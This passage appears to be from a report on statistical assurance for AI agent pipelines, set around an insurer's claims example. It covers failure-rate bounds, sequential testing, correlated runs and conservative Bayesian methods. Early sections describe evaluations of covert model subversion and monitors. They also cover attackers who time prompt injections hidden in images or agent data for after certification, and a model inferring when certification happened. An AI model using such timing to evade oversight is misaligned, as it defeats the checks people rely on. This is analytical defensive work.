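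Since then, the two largest developers have given outside evaluators somewhat more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's, and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

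Apollo Research's part of the OpenAI project shows how an assessor can test a clean record. A team of six will spend four months examining four claims about subversion, meaning that a model works covertly against its developers:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests and attempts at provocation do not bring subversion out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
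- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about internal use is that the record is clean, which is weak evidence unless the claim about detection is also true. The other two claims give reasons to expect a clean record that don't depend on the monitors. Apollo Research will publish its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for findings to be removed just because they are unfavorable.

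Nobody will send six people to examine payments for spoiled food, but an insurer can hire an outside tester to spend two weeks trying to get a wrong payment past the checks and the recorder. If the tester succeeds, the insurer has found a failure that thousands of ordinary claims might not have revealed.

### When somebody steers the inputs

Fraudsters also look for inputs that cause wrong payments, and they can choose when to use them. Suppose a gang discovers that a certain sentence hidden in a photograph makes the Amount agent pay $500 whatever the loss. If the gang files no claims until the insurer has approved the pipeline, the trial will be clean and every statistical statement about it will be correct, but the losses will begin after approval.

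Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates how much damage such an attacker can do. The analysis assumes that the attacker can tell when the system has received its certificate, that later results can't revoke the certificate, and that the attacker still has access to the system's inputs. The model inside the system need not be deceptive. An attacker who does nothing during the assessment leaves exactly the same evidence as no attacker at all, so no test can distinguish the two. If the certificate then allows H runs without inspection, the attacker can cause at least

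H × (v − p) × c

extra failures on average, where v is the failure rate under attack, p is the rate without an attack, and c is the probability that the assessment certifies a system that nobody is attacking.

If the certificate covers 10,000 claims, the gang's claims raise the failure rate from 0.5% to 3%, and an honest pipeline has a 90% chance of certification, the insurer should expect 225 extra wrong payments. With 3,000 test claims instead of 300, the insurer would know the ordinary failure rate much better, but it would still expect 225 extra wrong payments unless the longer trial made certification less likely.

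Singh tested this in two simulated settings. In the first, language models directed groups of robots, and the harmful event was a plan that placed robots closer together than a set threshold, rather than an actual collision. This happened in 22.5% and 45% of the episodes used to calibrate the two tasks, and in 34 of 36 episodes (94%) after an attacker who had waited for the certificate became active. In the second, the attacker hid instructions in data that a banking agent read. In a preregistered randomized comparison, Singh estimated 1.98 additional security violations for every four tasks (95% interval 1.67 to 2.29).

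Keeping the moment of certification secret would not necessarily help. Singh gave a language model the role of attacker and showed it only noisy receipts, which had an 80% chance of indicating a review during the assessment and a 20% chance afterwards. The model's average estimate of the probability that certification had happened was 0.07 during the assessment and 0.74 afterwards, compared with 0.14 and 0.49 when the receipts were random. The gang's task would be easier, because an insurer that suddenly answers claims within five minutes reveals that its pipeline is live.

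The experiments are limited because the banking agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now old model, and the certificates in some of the earlier experiments were easy to earn. The rule accumulated the likelihood ratio run by run and issued a certificate when it reached 160 to 1, but it only had to exclude event rates of 88% or more. In the robot task with a reference rate of 22.5%, three episodes in a row without an event were enough. The results therefore show that an attacker can wait and strike at the right time. The claim that a stricter test would not have helped rests on a mathematical argument, which holds only if the certificate is irrevocable and nobody inspects the later runs.

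An insurer can change both of those conditions by continuing to check a sample of claims after approval, updating the likelihood ratio, and withdrawing the approval if the evidence no longer supports it. Singh proves that such a monitor, if it allows for many possible attack strengths at once, limits the extra failures to roughly the square root of the number of runs, so 100 times as many runs would raise the limit only about tenfold. A monitor tuned to a single attack strength can miss weaker attacks, and the extra failures then grow in proportion to the number of runs. Against an attacker who knew the monitor's rule and its current reading, continuous monitoring reduced violations from 12 to 3.81 per 24 task opportunities.

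Some of that reduction came from the monitor stopping the agent, which then did fewer tasks of any kind. In the extreme case, an assessor who never certifies anything gives no false assurances. Singh concludes that comparisons between assessment procedures have to fix a minimum probability of certifying a system that nobody is attacking.

The same requirement applies when there is no attacker. An assessor who demands 300 test claims without a failure approves about 5% of pipelines with a 1% failure rate and 74% of those with a 0.1% rate. An assessor who demands 3,000 approves practically none of the first group, but only 5% of the second. A regulator who looks only at how many bad pipelines are approved will prefer the stricter assessor, and insurers with good pipelines will rarely get a certificate.

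## How many runs it takes to bound a failure rate

A trial of 300 claims with no failures bounds the failure rate at about 1%. An assessor can calculate how many runs any other limit requires and how a few failures would change the bound. Both calculations assume independent runs and the other premises in the previous section.

### A record without failures

The probability of n clean runs, (1 − p)ⁿ, shrinks as p rises. The upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which it has shrunk to α, which is 0.05 at the 95% confidence level:

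(1 − p)ⁿ = α, which gives p = 1 − α^(1/n).

To find how many clean runs show that p is below p*, the assessor solves the same equation for n and rounds up:

n = ln α / ln(1 − p*).

| Highest acceptable rate p* | Clean runs at 90% confidence | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

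Lowering the failure-rate limit tenfold takes about ten times as many runs. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more.

After n runs without a failure, the 95% confidence upper bound on the failure rate p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is slightly conservative. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives exact bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50, where the rule gives 15% and 6%. At 300 runs the difference is negligible.

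Medicine used the rule earlier, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion there to 1975. Drug companies use it to put an upper limit on the rate of a side effect that no patient in a trial had. The same article warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. This happens when people read the bound as an estimate. Fifty claims without an error are too few to rule out a 6% error rate in a pipeline, but they don't suggest that the rate is 6%.

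### A record with some failures

When a record contains k failures, the upper bound is the failure rate at which a record this good or better, with k failures or fewer, would have probability α:

Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summed from i = 0 to k.

C(n, i) is the number of ways i failures can fall among n runs. The p that solves the equation is the exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, bound. When k = 0, only the first term is left, and the equation becomes the one for a clean record. For larger k, finding p requires a computer, and any statistics program can do it.

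*CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control programs trained by trial and error in simulation, used this bound to calculate how many trials it takes to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. The table lists those numbers beside the ones for the insurer's 1% limit at 95% confidence.

| Failures seen | Runs needed for a 1% limit at 95% confidence | Observed failure rate | Runs needed for a 5% limit at 90% confidence |
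|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% | 45 |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% | 77 |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% | 105 |
| 3 | 773 | 0.39% | 132 |

To show that the true failure rate is below 1%, the insurer needs 174 more runs if one failure occurs, another 155 if a second occurs, and another 145 if a third occurs. Even with three failures, the observed rate has to be less than half the limit. If a pipeline's observed rate is just under 1%, showing that its true rate is below 1% takes a very long trial.

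For the 97% success rate in the earlier examples, the same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 7.6% from 3 failures in 100 runs and about 4% from 30 failures in 1,000. With only the smaller trial as evidence, the insurer could be facing as many as 760 wrong decisions a month.

Every failure must stay in the record, and the pipeline must not change during the test. If the builders fix the cause of the first failure and continue to 473 runs, the runs before the fix come from a version that no longer exists.

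### Failing a good pipeline

The confidence level limits the chance of certifying a bad pipeline, but a good pipeline can still be likely to fail. The 299-run test fails about a quarter of pipelines with a true failure rate of 0.1% and 78% of those with a rate of 0.5%, which is half the limit. A pipeline needs a failure rate of about 0.035%, or one claim in 2,800, to have a 90% chance of passing.

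The insurer can reduce this risk by running a longer test that allows some failures.

| Plan, fixed in advance | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% | At 0.5% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 runs, no failures | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 473 runs, at most 1 failure | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 628 runs, at most 2 failures | 5% | 39% | 97% |
| 1,049 runs, at most 5 failures | 5% | 57% | Over 99% |

All four plans protect customers equally well against a pipeline that gets 1% of claims wrong, but they differ in how likely they are to reject an insurer's pipeline that meets the limit. If the pipeline fails on about one in 1,000 claims, increasing the trial from 299 to 628 claims cuts the chance of an undeserved rejection from 26% to 3%. If it fails on 0.5% of claims, its chance of passing is close to even, even with 1,049 runs.

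The regulator also has a reason to care when a good pipeline fails by bad luck, because its builders will be sure the test was wrong, and the easiest response is to repeat the test.

### Testing until the record looks good

Suppose the insurer plans to certify a pipeline after 299 claims with no failures, but one claim fails. The table gives 473 runs for one failure, so the insurer extends the test to 473. After a second failure it extends the test to 628, and so on. Each number is correct if the insurer chose it in advance, but extending the test after each failure gives a pipeline with a 1% failure rate several chances to pass. Its probability of passing is 5% at 299 runs, and rises to 7.6% by 473, 9.3% by 628 and 10.7% by 773. If the insurer kept extending the test indefinitely, it would eventually certify the pipeline, because random variation would at some point make the number of failures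 low enough to pass.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by requiring that a valid procedure have at most probability α of ever certifying an unsafe system, whenever it stops. The paper studies tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task, where a clean record means that every attempt failed. It notes that if the tester chooses the number of trials or the acceptance rule after seeing results, the combined rule needs its own calibration.

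The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance and report whatever bound results. An insurer that commits to 1,000 runs can show a failure rate below 1% if at most four fail, with no decisions to make during testing.

A sequential test lets the insurer look at the record after every claim. The test uses the likelihood ratio from the last section, here comparing a failure rate of 0.1% against 1%. The ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1. The insurer certifies the pipeline if the ratio ever reaches 20.

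This rule is safe at every stopping point because the ratio doesn't grow on average when the true failure rate is 1%. It rises a little on 99% of runs and falls sharply on the other 1%, and these changes cancel out (0.99 × 1.009 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1). A quantity that starts at 1, is never negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the true rate is above 1%, the chance is even smaller.

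| Failures so far | Runs needed with a plan fixed in advance | Runs needed with the sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 |

Checking the results as they come in takes 33 extra runs on a clean record and more after each failure. In return, one unlucky claim no longer rules out a good pipeline. A pipeline with a true failure rate of 0.1% is practically certain to pass eventually, after about 450 runs on average. One with a rate of 0.5% passes about half the time, if the insurer is prepared to wait.

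Abraham Wald's original sequential test also has a lower line at which the tester gives up. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies the test to AI agents to detect whether a change has made an agent worse. Each check returns pass, fail or inconclusive, and an inconclusive result means the tester needs more runs. With a fixed number of trials, detecting a ten-point drop takes about 100 trials per scenario if the tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop. For 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 per run, one check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. In Bhardwaj's experiments, sequential testing needed 78% fewer trials.

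One researcher measured the saving by testing his own tool on three scenarios, with runs that cost about three cents each. The saving also depends on the size of the difference. A test can detect a ten-point drop quickly, but no method can greatly reduce the number of runs needed for a 0.1% bound, because each clean run adds so little evidence.

### Runs that go wrong together

Suppose the insurer has only 30 test claims and runs each one ten times without a failure. The 300 runs are not independent, so they support a weaker bound on the failure rate than 1%.

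Survey statisticians have a correction for this. If g is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task, which is 0 when their outcomes are unrelated and 1 when they always end the same way, then n runs carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (g − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With n = 300, g = 10 and ρ = 0.5, that is 300 / 5.5, or about 55.

| Correlation within a task | Equivalent independent runs | 95% upper bound if all 300 are clean |
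|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 0.8 | 37 | 7.9% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

The correction comes from the margin of error of an average, so it is only a rough guide for a record with no failures. The amount of evidence lost depends on how the failures cluster. Under one common model, the beta-binomial, in which each task has its own failure rate, 300 such runs count as 88 independent ones and the bound is 3.4%. That is still more than three times the bound the insurer would get by treating the runs as independent.

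The insurer can't estimate the correlation from a record with no failures, because the ten runs of each claim would all agree whether the correlation were 0 or 1. The estimate needs data that include failures, such as an earlier version's trial or a benchmark. Li and colleagues' repeated attempts at business tasks, for example, imply a correlation of about 0.8. An insurer with no such data should assume the worst row of the table, or avoid the problem by running 300 different claims once each.

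Different claims can also fail together. Suppose the weather service delivers the wrong date on one day in 100, every claim fails on that day, and every claim succeeds on all other days. The failure rate is 1%. If the insurer tests 300 claims on a single day, the trial has a 99% chance of showing no failures. If it tests ten claims a day for 30 days, the chance is 74%. The chance falls to the formula's 5% only if the insurer spreads the 300 claims over 300 days.

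Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the same warning in a more general form. Their guarantee requires that an agent's chance of success stay below the measured value after every possible history, including anything the tester can't see. Their counterexample shows that limiting the average chance of success is not enough, because a hidden condition shared by all attempts can make them succeed together.

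Published results often leave out the information readers need to make such corrections. Singh looked at zero and near-zero results that AI developers reported. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic's denominator counted tasks with up to 30 attempts each, and in the Gemini report the number of attempts per challenge varied from 5 to 30. None of these counts can go into the formula as independent runs. A 0% without a denominator is even less useful, since it may be rounded. Singh chose the examples because they were near zero, so they don't show how common these omissions are.

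### Earning unattended operation through clean runs

Some firms want a person to approve each of a pipeline's actions at first, then let it act without approval after enough approvals in a row. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, September 2026) derives how many approvals that should take. Taneja and Weber's company, Pheo, sells a gate that sits between a software agent and the computer it works on. The gate uses fixed rules, with no language model, to sort every command into one of 33 classes. For each class on each resource, such as file changes in one software project, it counts approved runs, and a single rejection resets the count to zero.

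The operator chooses the highest acceptable failure rate for a class, and the zero-failure formula gives the number of consecutive approvals required. The last column below, which is not in the original table, shows how this requirement affects an agent whose true failure rate is a tenth of the limit.

| Actions | Acceptable failure rate | Clean approvals in a row | Average total approvals, agent exactly at the limit | Average total, agent ten times better |
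|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation, tests, reading | 10% | 29 | 202 | 34 |
| Shell commands, routine code, screen interaction | 5% | 59 | 392 | 69 |
| Business logic, dependencies, merges | 2% | 149 | 965 | 174 |
| No class assigned, an example of a stricter limit | 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 | 697 |
| 13 classes of severe actions | 0% | Never | – | – |

The 13 classes in the bottom row include running code fetched from the internet, reading passwords, deleting data, changing access rights and releasing software to users. No number of clean runs is enough to permit them, because a good record doesn't make an action reversible. In a claims pipeline, changing the bank account on a customer's file might belong in that row.

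Taneja and Weber present the table as a proposal. Their product applies a single threshold to every class, with a default of ten clean approvals. They argue against this default themselves, because ten clean approvals cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9% at 95% confidence.

Taneja and Weber acknowledge that their count includes only actions a person approved, and that the agent will later act without that approval. A period without failures may therefore reflect the reviewer's vigilance as much as the agent's reliability. The scheme bounds the failure rate under review, but the operator needs the rate without review, and Taneja and Weber know of no way to close that gap from the approval record alone. The insurer can narrow it by running the pipeline alongside its handlers, as in the last section, and counting every disagreement as a possible failure.

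Like any restarted count, this one undermines the 95% confidence level. An agent that fails on 10% of shell commands, twice the limit, will still qualify after about 5,000 approvals on average. It would almost never qualify if the operator applied the sequential test to the whole record, including the hundreds of rejections.

Taneja and Weber add that there is no correction for running many such counts side by side. If 100 counts were run at 95% confidence, each for an agent whose failure rate is just at the limit, about five would pass wrongly in a single round, and the chance of at least one wrong pass would be 99.4%.

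### From a rate per run to a risk over time

A low failure rate per run can still mean that a failure is almost certain to happen. The probability of at least one failure in H future runs is

1 − (1 − p)ᴴ.

At a failure rate of 0.1%, 1,000 runs have a 63% chance of at least one failure. The insurer's pipeline processes 1,000 claims in about three days. At 10,000 claims a month, it would average ten failures a month, and a month with none would suggest that the outcome check had stopped working.

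Ten wrong amounts a month on $250 claims may be acceptable. For a failure that must not happen, the insurer has to start from the assurance it wants and work out how many runs it needs. A 95% chance of getting through a month without such a failure requires a failure rate below about one in 195,000 claims. Showing this at 95% confidence takes some 584,000 runs without a failure, or almost five years of claims. In general, a firm that wants this much assurance about its next H runs needs a failure-free record about 58 times as long. Only other kinds of evidence can shorten the record needed, and Bayesian methods can combine them with the count.

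### How the demand grows with severity

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organization RAND on how many miles autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate that they are as safe as human drivers. It treats each mile as a run and uses the failure rates of American drivers in 2013 as the limit.

| What the test has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
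|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles, all without a single death. The second row is more realistic because it allows for failures and for the risk of rejecting a good system, but it would take the same fleet about 500 years. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, the distance would be 215 billion miles. The paper concluded that test driving alone cannot provide the evidence needed on deaths and injuries.

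*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this and similar estimates use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the first row, which uses the exact zero-failure formula. It is weak for the second row, because a test of that length would produce about 100 deaths, and Kalra and Paddock use the normal approximation only where they expect more than 30 failures.

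Peter Bishop of the safety consultancy Adelard gave a reply more useful to an insurer in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), which suggests counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags will keep most crashes from becoming fatal whoever is driving, so counting crashes would take only about a million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. This works only if a driverless car's crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's. The insurer could likewise use wrong amounts, which are common, as a stand-in for rarer and worse errors, but only where both have the same causes. It can learn very little from miscalculated deductions about whether an agent will send a customer's bank details to a stranger.

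Industrial safety engineers faced the same calculation earlier. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, by how often a system may fail. Annex D of its Part 7 lists how much failure-free use existing software needs to qualify for each level. The table below, reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), gives the figures for systems that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown.

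| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Failure-free demands at 95% confidence | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 460 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

The figures in the 95% column come from applying the rule of three to the stricter end of each range. For systems that run continuously, the standard sets failure rates per hour. Demonstrating SIL 4 at 95% confidence takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single device.

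The annex is guidance, not a requirement, and its critics consider even the lower levels out of reach. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, says the lowest level for continuous operation requires nearly 500,000 failure-free hours at 99% confidence. During that time, the software must not change, it must run under exactly the conditions of its future use, and failure detection must be perfect. The chapter calls these conditions "all but inapplicable in most cases for software".

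Daniels and Tudor reject the idea that software has a failure rate. The formulas for bounding one assume that every run has the same probability of success. But a program that adds one to a counter on every run may work 65,535 times and fail on the next, when the counter overflows. A program that mishandles leap days could run correctly from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, which is 35,040 hours, and fail on 29 February. Under the aviation software standard DO-178C, engineers likewise can't derive a failure rate from how carefully a program was developed.

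Defenders of the statistical approach answer that although a program always fails on the same input, nobody knows when that input will arrive, so failures are random from the user's point of view. This fits the claims pipeline well, since claims arrive unpredictably and the language model's output varies from run to run. It answers the leap-day example less well, because a pipeline that has only processed claims from summer storms has no record for frozen pipes. An agent that carries notes from one claim to the next also has the same kind of memory as the counter.

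Daniels and Tudor also hold that the tester must start again after any observed failure. That is too strict, because the binomial bound can account for failures as long as nobody corrects their causes. They are right that any change to the software restarts the count unless someone can justify keeping the earlier data. At 10,000 claims a month, the insurer would need 30 months to collect the 300,000 failure-free runs for SIL 4, and its model supplier is unlikely to leave the model unchanged for that long.

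## What earlier evidence can add, and when the system changes

The bounds in the last section use only counted runs. The insurer usually knows more about its pipeline, such as how its checks work and how earlier versions performed. This prior evidence, which comes from outside the counted runs, could shorten a trial that would otherwise take years. It also matters whenever the model's supplier releases an update, because the insurer then has no runs of the new version.

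### Where testing runs out

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how low a failure rate anyone can demonstrate for complex software. Their main example is an aviation requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, a system that just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

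One way to reach a low failure rate is to test the software, fix whatever goes wrong and keep testing. Littlewood and Strigini applied a statistical model to failure data from the testing of a command and control system to estimate, after each failure, the average time until the next one.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated average time to the next failure | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
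| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Test time grew almost twelvefold while the time between failures grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later repairs remove faults that rarely caused failures. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. The table covers one system and one model, but they consistently report the same pattern in their other work. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and only a long period without failures can show that it didn't.

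How much does such a period reveal? If software has run for a time t₀ without failing, Littlewood and Strigini calculate the probability that it will run for a further time t as

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If a system completes a test period without failure, the chance that it will run equally long again without failure is one half. For even odds of surviving a billion hours, testers would need a billion failure-free hours, which is more than 100,000 years. This result assumes that failures arrive at random at a constant rate, that nobody changes the software, and that the tests resemble real use. It also assumes that, before testing, the observer treats all failure rates as equally plausible, which Littlewood and Strigini concede is rather unrealistic.

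An assessor with no prior opinion who sees 300 clean claims should expect a 50% chance that the next 300 will be clean, and about a 3% chance that all of next month's 10,000 will be. For a 95% chance of a clean month, the formula requires a clean record of 190,000 claims, or 19 times the month's volume. The last section's figure was 58 times the month's volume because its method required 95% confidence in the failure rate and then a 95% chance of a clean month at that rate, while the new formula combines both uncertainties in one probability. With either method, the insurer would wait more than a year and a half.

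Strong prior beliefs would reduce the testing needed, but Littlewood and Strigini show how strong they have to be. Suppose an observer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In the most favorable of their examples, the observer must already have put that chance at about 46% before the test, so the test added very little.

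They looked for evidence that could justify such beliefs and found only modest help. If a development method has produced n reliable systems out of n, and the observer had no opinion of it beforehand, the chance that the next system will be reliable is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is 92%, which is far too low for an aircraft. The calculation also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, although nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between programs. Having separate teams write several versions of a program helps less than one might hope, because the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Similarly, a second language model that checks the Intake agent's reading of a blurred photograph may misread the photograph too.

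An insurer whose highest acceptable failure rate is 1% or 0.1% can realistically collect hundreds or thousands of runs, and prior evidence of ordinary strength can noticeably change how many it needs.

### Stating a belief and updating it

Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution, which gives the plausibility the assessor assigns to each possible failure rate before the trial. The assessor multiplies each rate's plausibility by the probability of the observed record at that rate, then rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives the posterior distribution. After a trial with no failures, high failure rates are much less plausible than before and low ones are more plausible.

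A complete prior is hard to defend because it requires an opinion about every possible failure rate. An assessor might be able to defend the statement "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1%", perhaps from experience with similar pipelines. Few could defend how much of that 80% belongs near 0.01% rather than near 0.09%, or where the other 20% lies. When a trial has few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on these details.

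A small remaining doubt can also contribute more to the expected failure rate than the main belief does. Strigini (2025) gave a workshop example in which someone is 90% sure that a system fails once in ten million missions, but allows a 10% chance that it fails once in a hundred. The average is about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the 10% chance. He suggested backing up the main claim with a weaker one that would hold even if the main claim were wrong. If the weaker claim here were one failure in 10,000 missions, the average would drop to about one in 100,000.

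*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference, which avoids the unjustified details by having the assessor state only the partial belief. The method then reports the lowest confidence that any prior distribution fitting this belief would give after the trial.

Suppose the assessor is 80% confident that p is at most 0.1%, and the highest acceptable rate p* is 1%. A clean record is least likely for a good pipeline if its rate is exactly 0.1%, so the least favorable prior puts the whole 80% there. It puts the remaining 20% just above 1%, where an unacceptable pipeline has the best chance of a clean record. If θ is the prior confidence and ε the rate it refers to, the confidence that p is below p* after n clean runs is at least

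θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p*)ⁿ].

After 100 clean claims, the first term is 0.8 × 0.905 = 0.724 and the second is 0.2 × 0.366 = 0.073, so the confidence is 0.724 / 0.797, or 91%. It reaches 95% after 173 clean claims.

| Prior confidence that p is at most 0.1% | Clean runs for 95% confidence that p is below 1% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |

Compared with the 299 clean runs required without prior evidence, a strong belief that the pipeline is acceptable shortens the trial and a weak one lengthens it. The 95% confidence also means something different in each calculation. In the earlier one, it limits how often the test passes a bad pipeline, whatever anyone believes. In the Bayesian one, it is the probability that this particular pipeline is acceptable, given the assessor's belief, so a regulator who doesn't share that belief has no reason to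 accept the result.

With only this belief, the insurer also cannot claim a limit below 0.1%, however many clean runs there are, because the pipeline's rate might be exactly 0.1%. For a trial that allows one failure, the assessor also has to state the lowest possible failure rate, since a practically perfect pipeline would almost never fail. If that rate is one in 10,000 and the prior confidence is 80%, the trial takes 621 runs, more than the 473 needed without a prior.

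### How many test miles a belief can save

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied the method to RAND's question about self-driving cars. The goal was to show with 95% confidence, after a test with no deaths, that the cars' death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

| Belief before road testing | Miles without a death |
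|---|---|
| None (RAND's calculation) | 275 million |
| 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers | 69 million |
| 10% confident of the same | 476 million |

Strong prior confidence cuts the required distance by three-quarters, but that saving disappears after a death. With one death, the conservative method requires 3.88 billion miles to support a limit of about four deaths per billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence. An ordinary Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally plausible requires 1.15 billion.

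The argument depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues' best answer is a separate safety subsystem that contains no machine learning and has a simple job, such as stopping the car. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional methods, and experience with similar systems shows how often that verification turned out to be right. But Zhao and colleagues describe justifying beliefs strong enough for the low death rates society wants from self-driving cars as an unsolved problem.

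The insurer has strong prior evidence about some failures and very little about others. Ordinary code rejects any payment above $500, and an engineer can verify that code in an afternoon, so the insurer can be nearly certain that the pipeline will not pay $5,000 for a freezer of food. No comparable check prevents wrong refusals. A single confidence figure for the whole pipeline would apply the insurer's near-certainty about overpayments to refusals, where nothing supports it, so the insurer has to state a separate belief about each class of failure.

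### When more clean runs lower confidence

The formula also assumes that runs are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) presents a model in which the assessor can doubt this. The model has two unknowns, the failure rate and the probability that a run fails if the previous one failed. If the two are equal, the runs are independent. If the second is higher, failures cluster. In the extreme case, every run in a test ends the same way, as in the earlier example of testing on a single day, so even a long test of a pipeline with a 1% failure rate has a 99% chance of showing no failures.

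If the assessor with 80% prior confidence assigns 5 of the remaining 20 percentage points of doubt to this extreme case, the least favorable prior gives the following results.

| Clean runs | Confidence that p is below 1% if runs are certainly independent | Confidence with the 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 100 | 91% | 87% |
| 300 | 98% | 91% |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | 86% |
| 3,000 | Over 99% | 45% |
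| 5,000 | Over 99% | 10% |

With the doubt included, confidence peaks at about 91% and then falls with every further success, so it never reaches 95%. A pipeline that fails on one claim in 1,000 would be expected to fail about three times in 3,000 claims, and has only a 5% chance of a clean record. A pipeline whose test runs all end the same way has a 99% chance of a clean record. As the clean record grows, it increasingly suggests a problem with the test rather than a good pipeline. Salako and Zhao mention problems such as cases that are too easy and outcome checks that miss failures.

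Even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on the failure rate. In one example, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the tests are certainly independent, the upper bound at 99% confidence is 4.7 failures per 100,000. A 0.35% doubt about clustering raises that bound to one failure in ten, more than 2,000 times as high.

Confidence does not fall in this way if the system may have no faults, since a faultless system could produce a clean record of any length. Salako and Zhao give the example of a simple protection system for a nuclear reactor that an assessor is 70% sure has no faults. Confidence in it keeps rising as the clean record grows, but levels off below certainty. No insurer can claim that a pipeline built on a language model may have no faults, although it might claim this about the check on the $500 limit.

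A few failures can also help. A record with both failures and successes rules out the extreme case in which all runs end the same way. With enough later successes, confidence can then approach certainty. This too requires sufficient prior confidence. If the assessor considers clustering at least as probable as a good system and the failures are few and isolated, the worst-case confidence stays at zero however many successes follow.

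These results describe the most pessimistic case that the stated beliefs allow. An assessor who can also justify some confidence in a rate far below 0.1% will see the decline begin later. Still, the results suggest that before running thousands more claims, the insurer should plant errors to see whether the handlers notice them, and test on different days and with the weather service switched off to see whether favorable conditions were hiding failures. If this work reduces the doubt from 5% to 1%, 300 clean claims give 97% confidence.

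### Failures of unknown type

Suppose the insurer's log shows one wrong decision but not whether the pipeline refused a valid claim or paid an invalid one. Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied this kind of gap in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. Their example is a monitor in a self-driving car that allows a planned maneuver or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They compared conservative Bayesian calculations that use the type of each failure with ones that don't.

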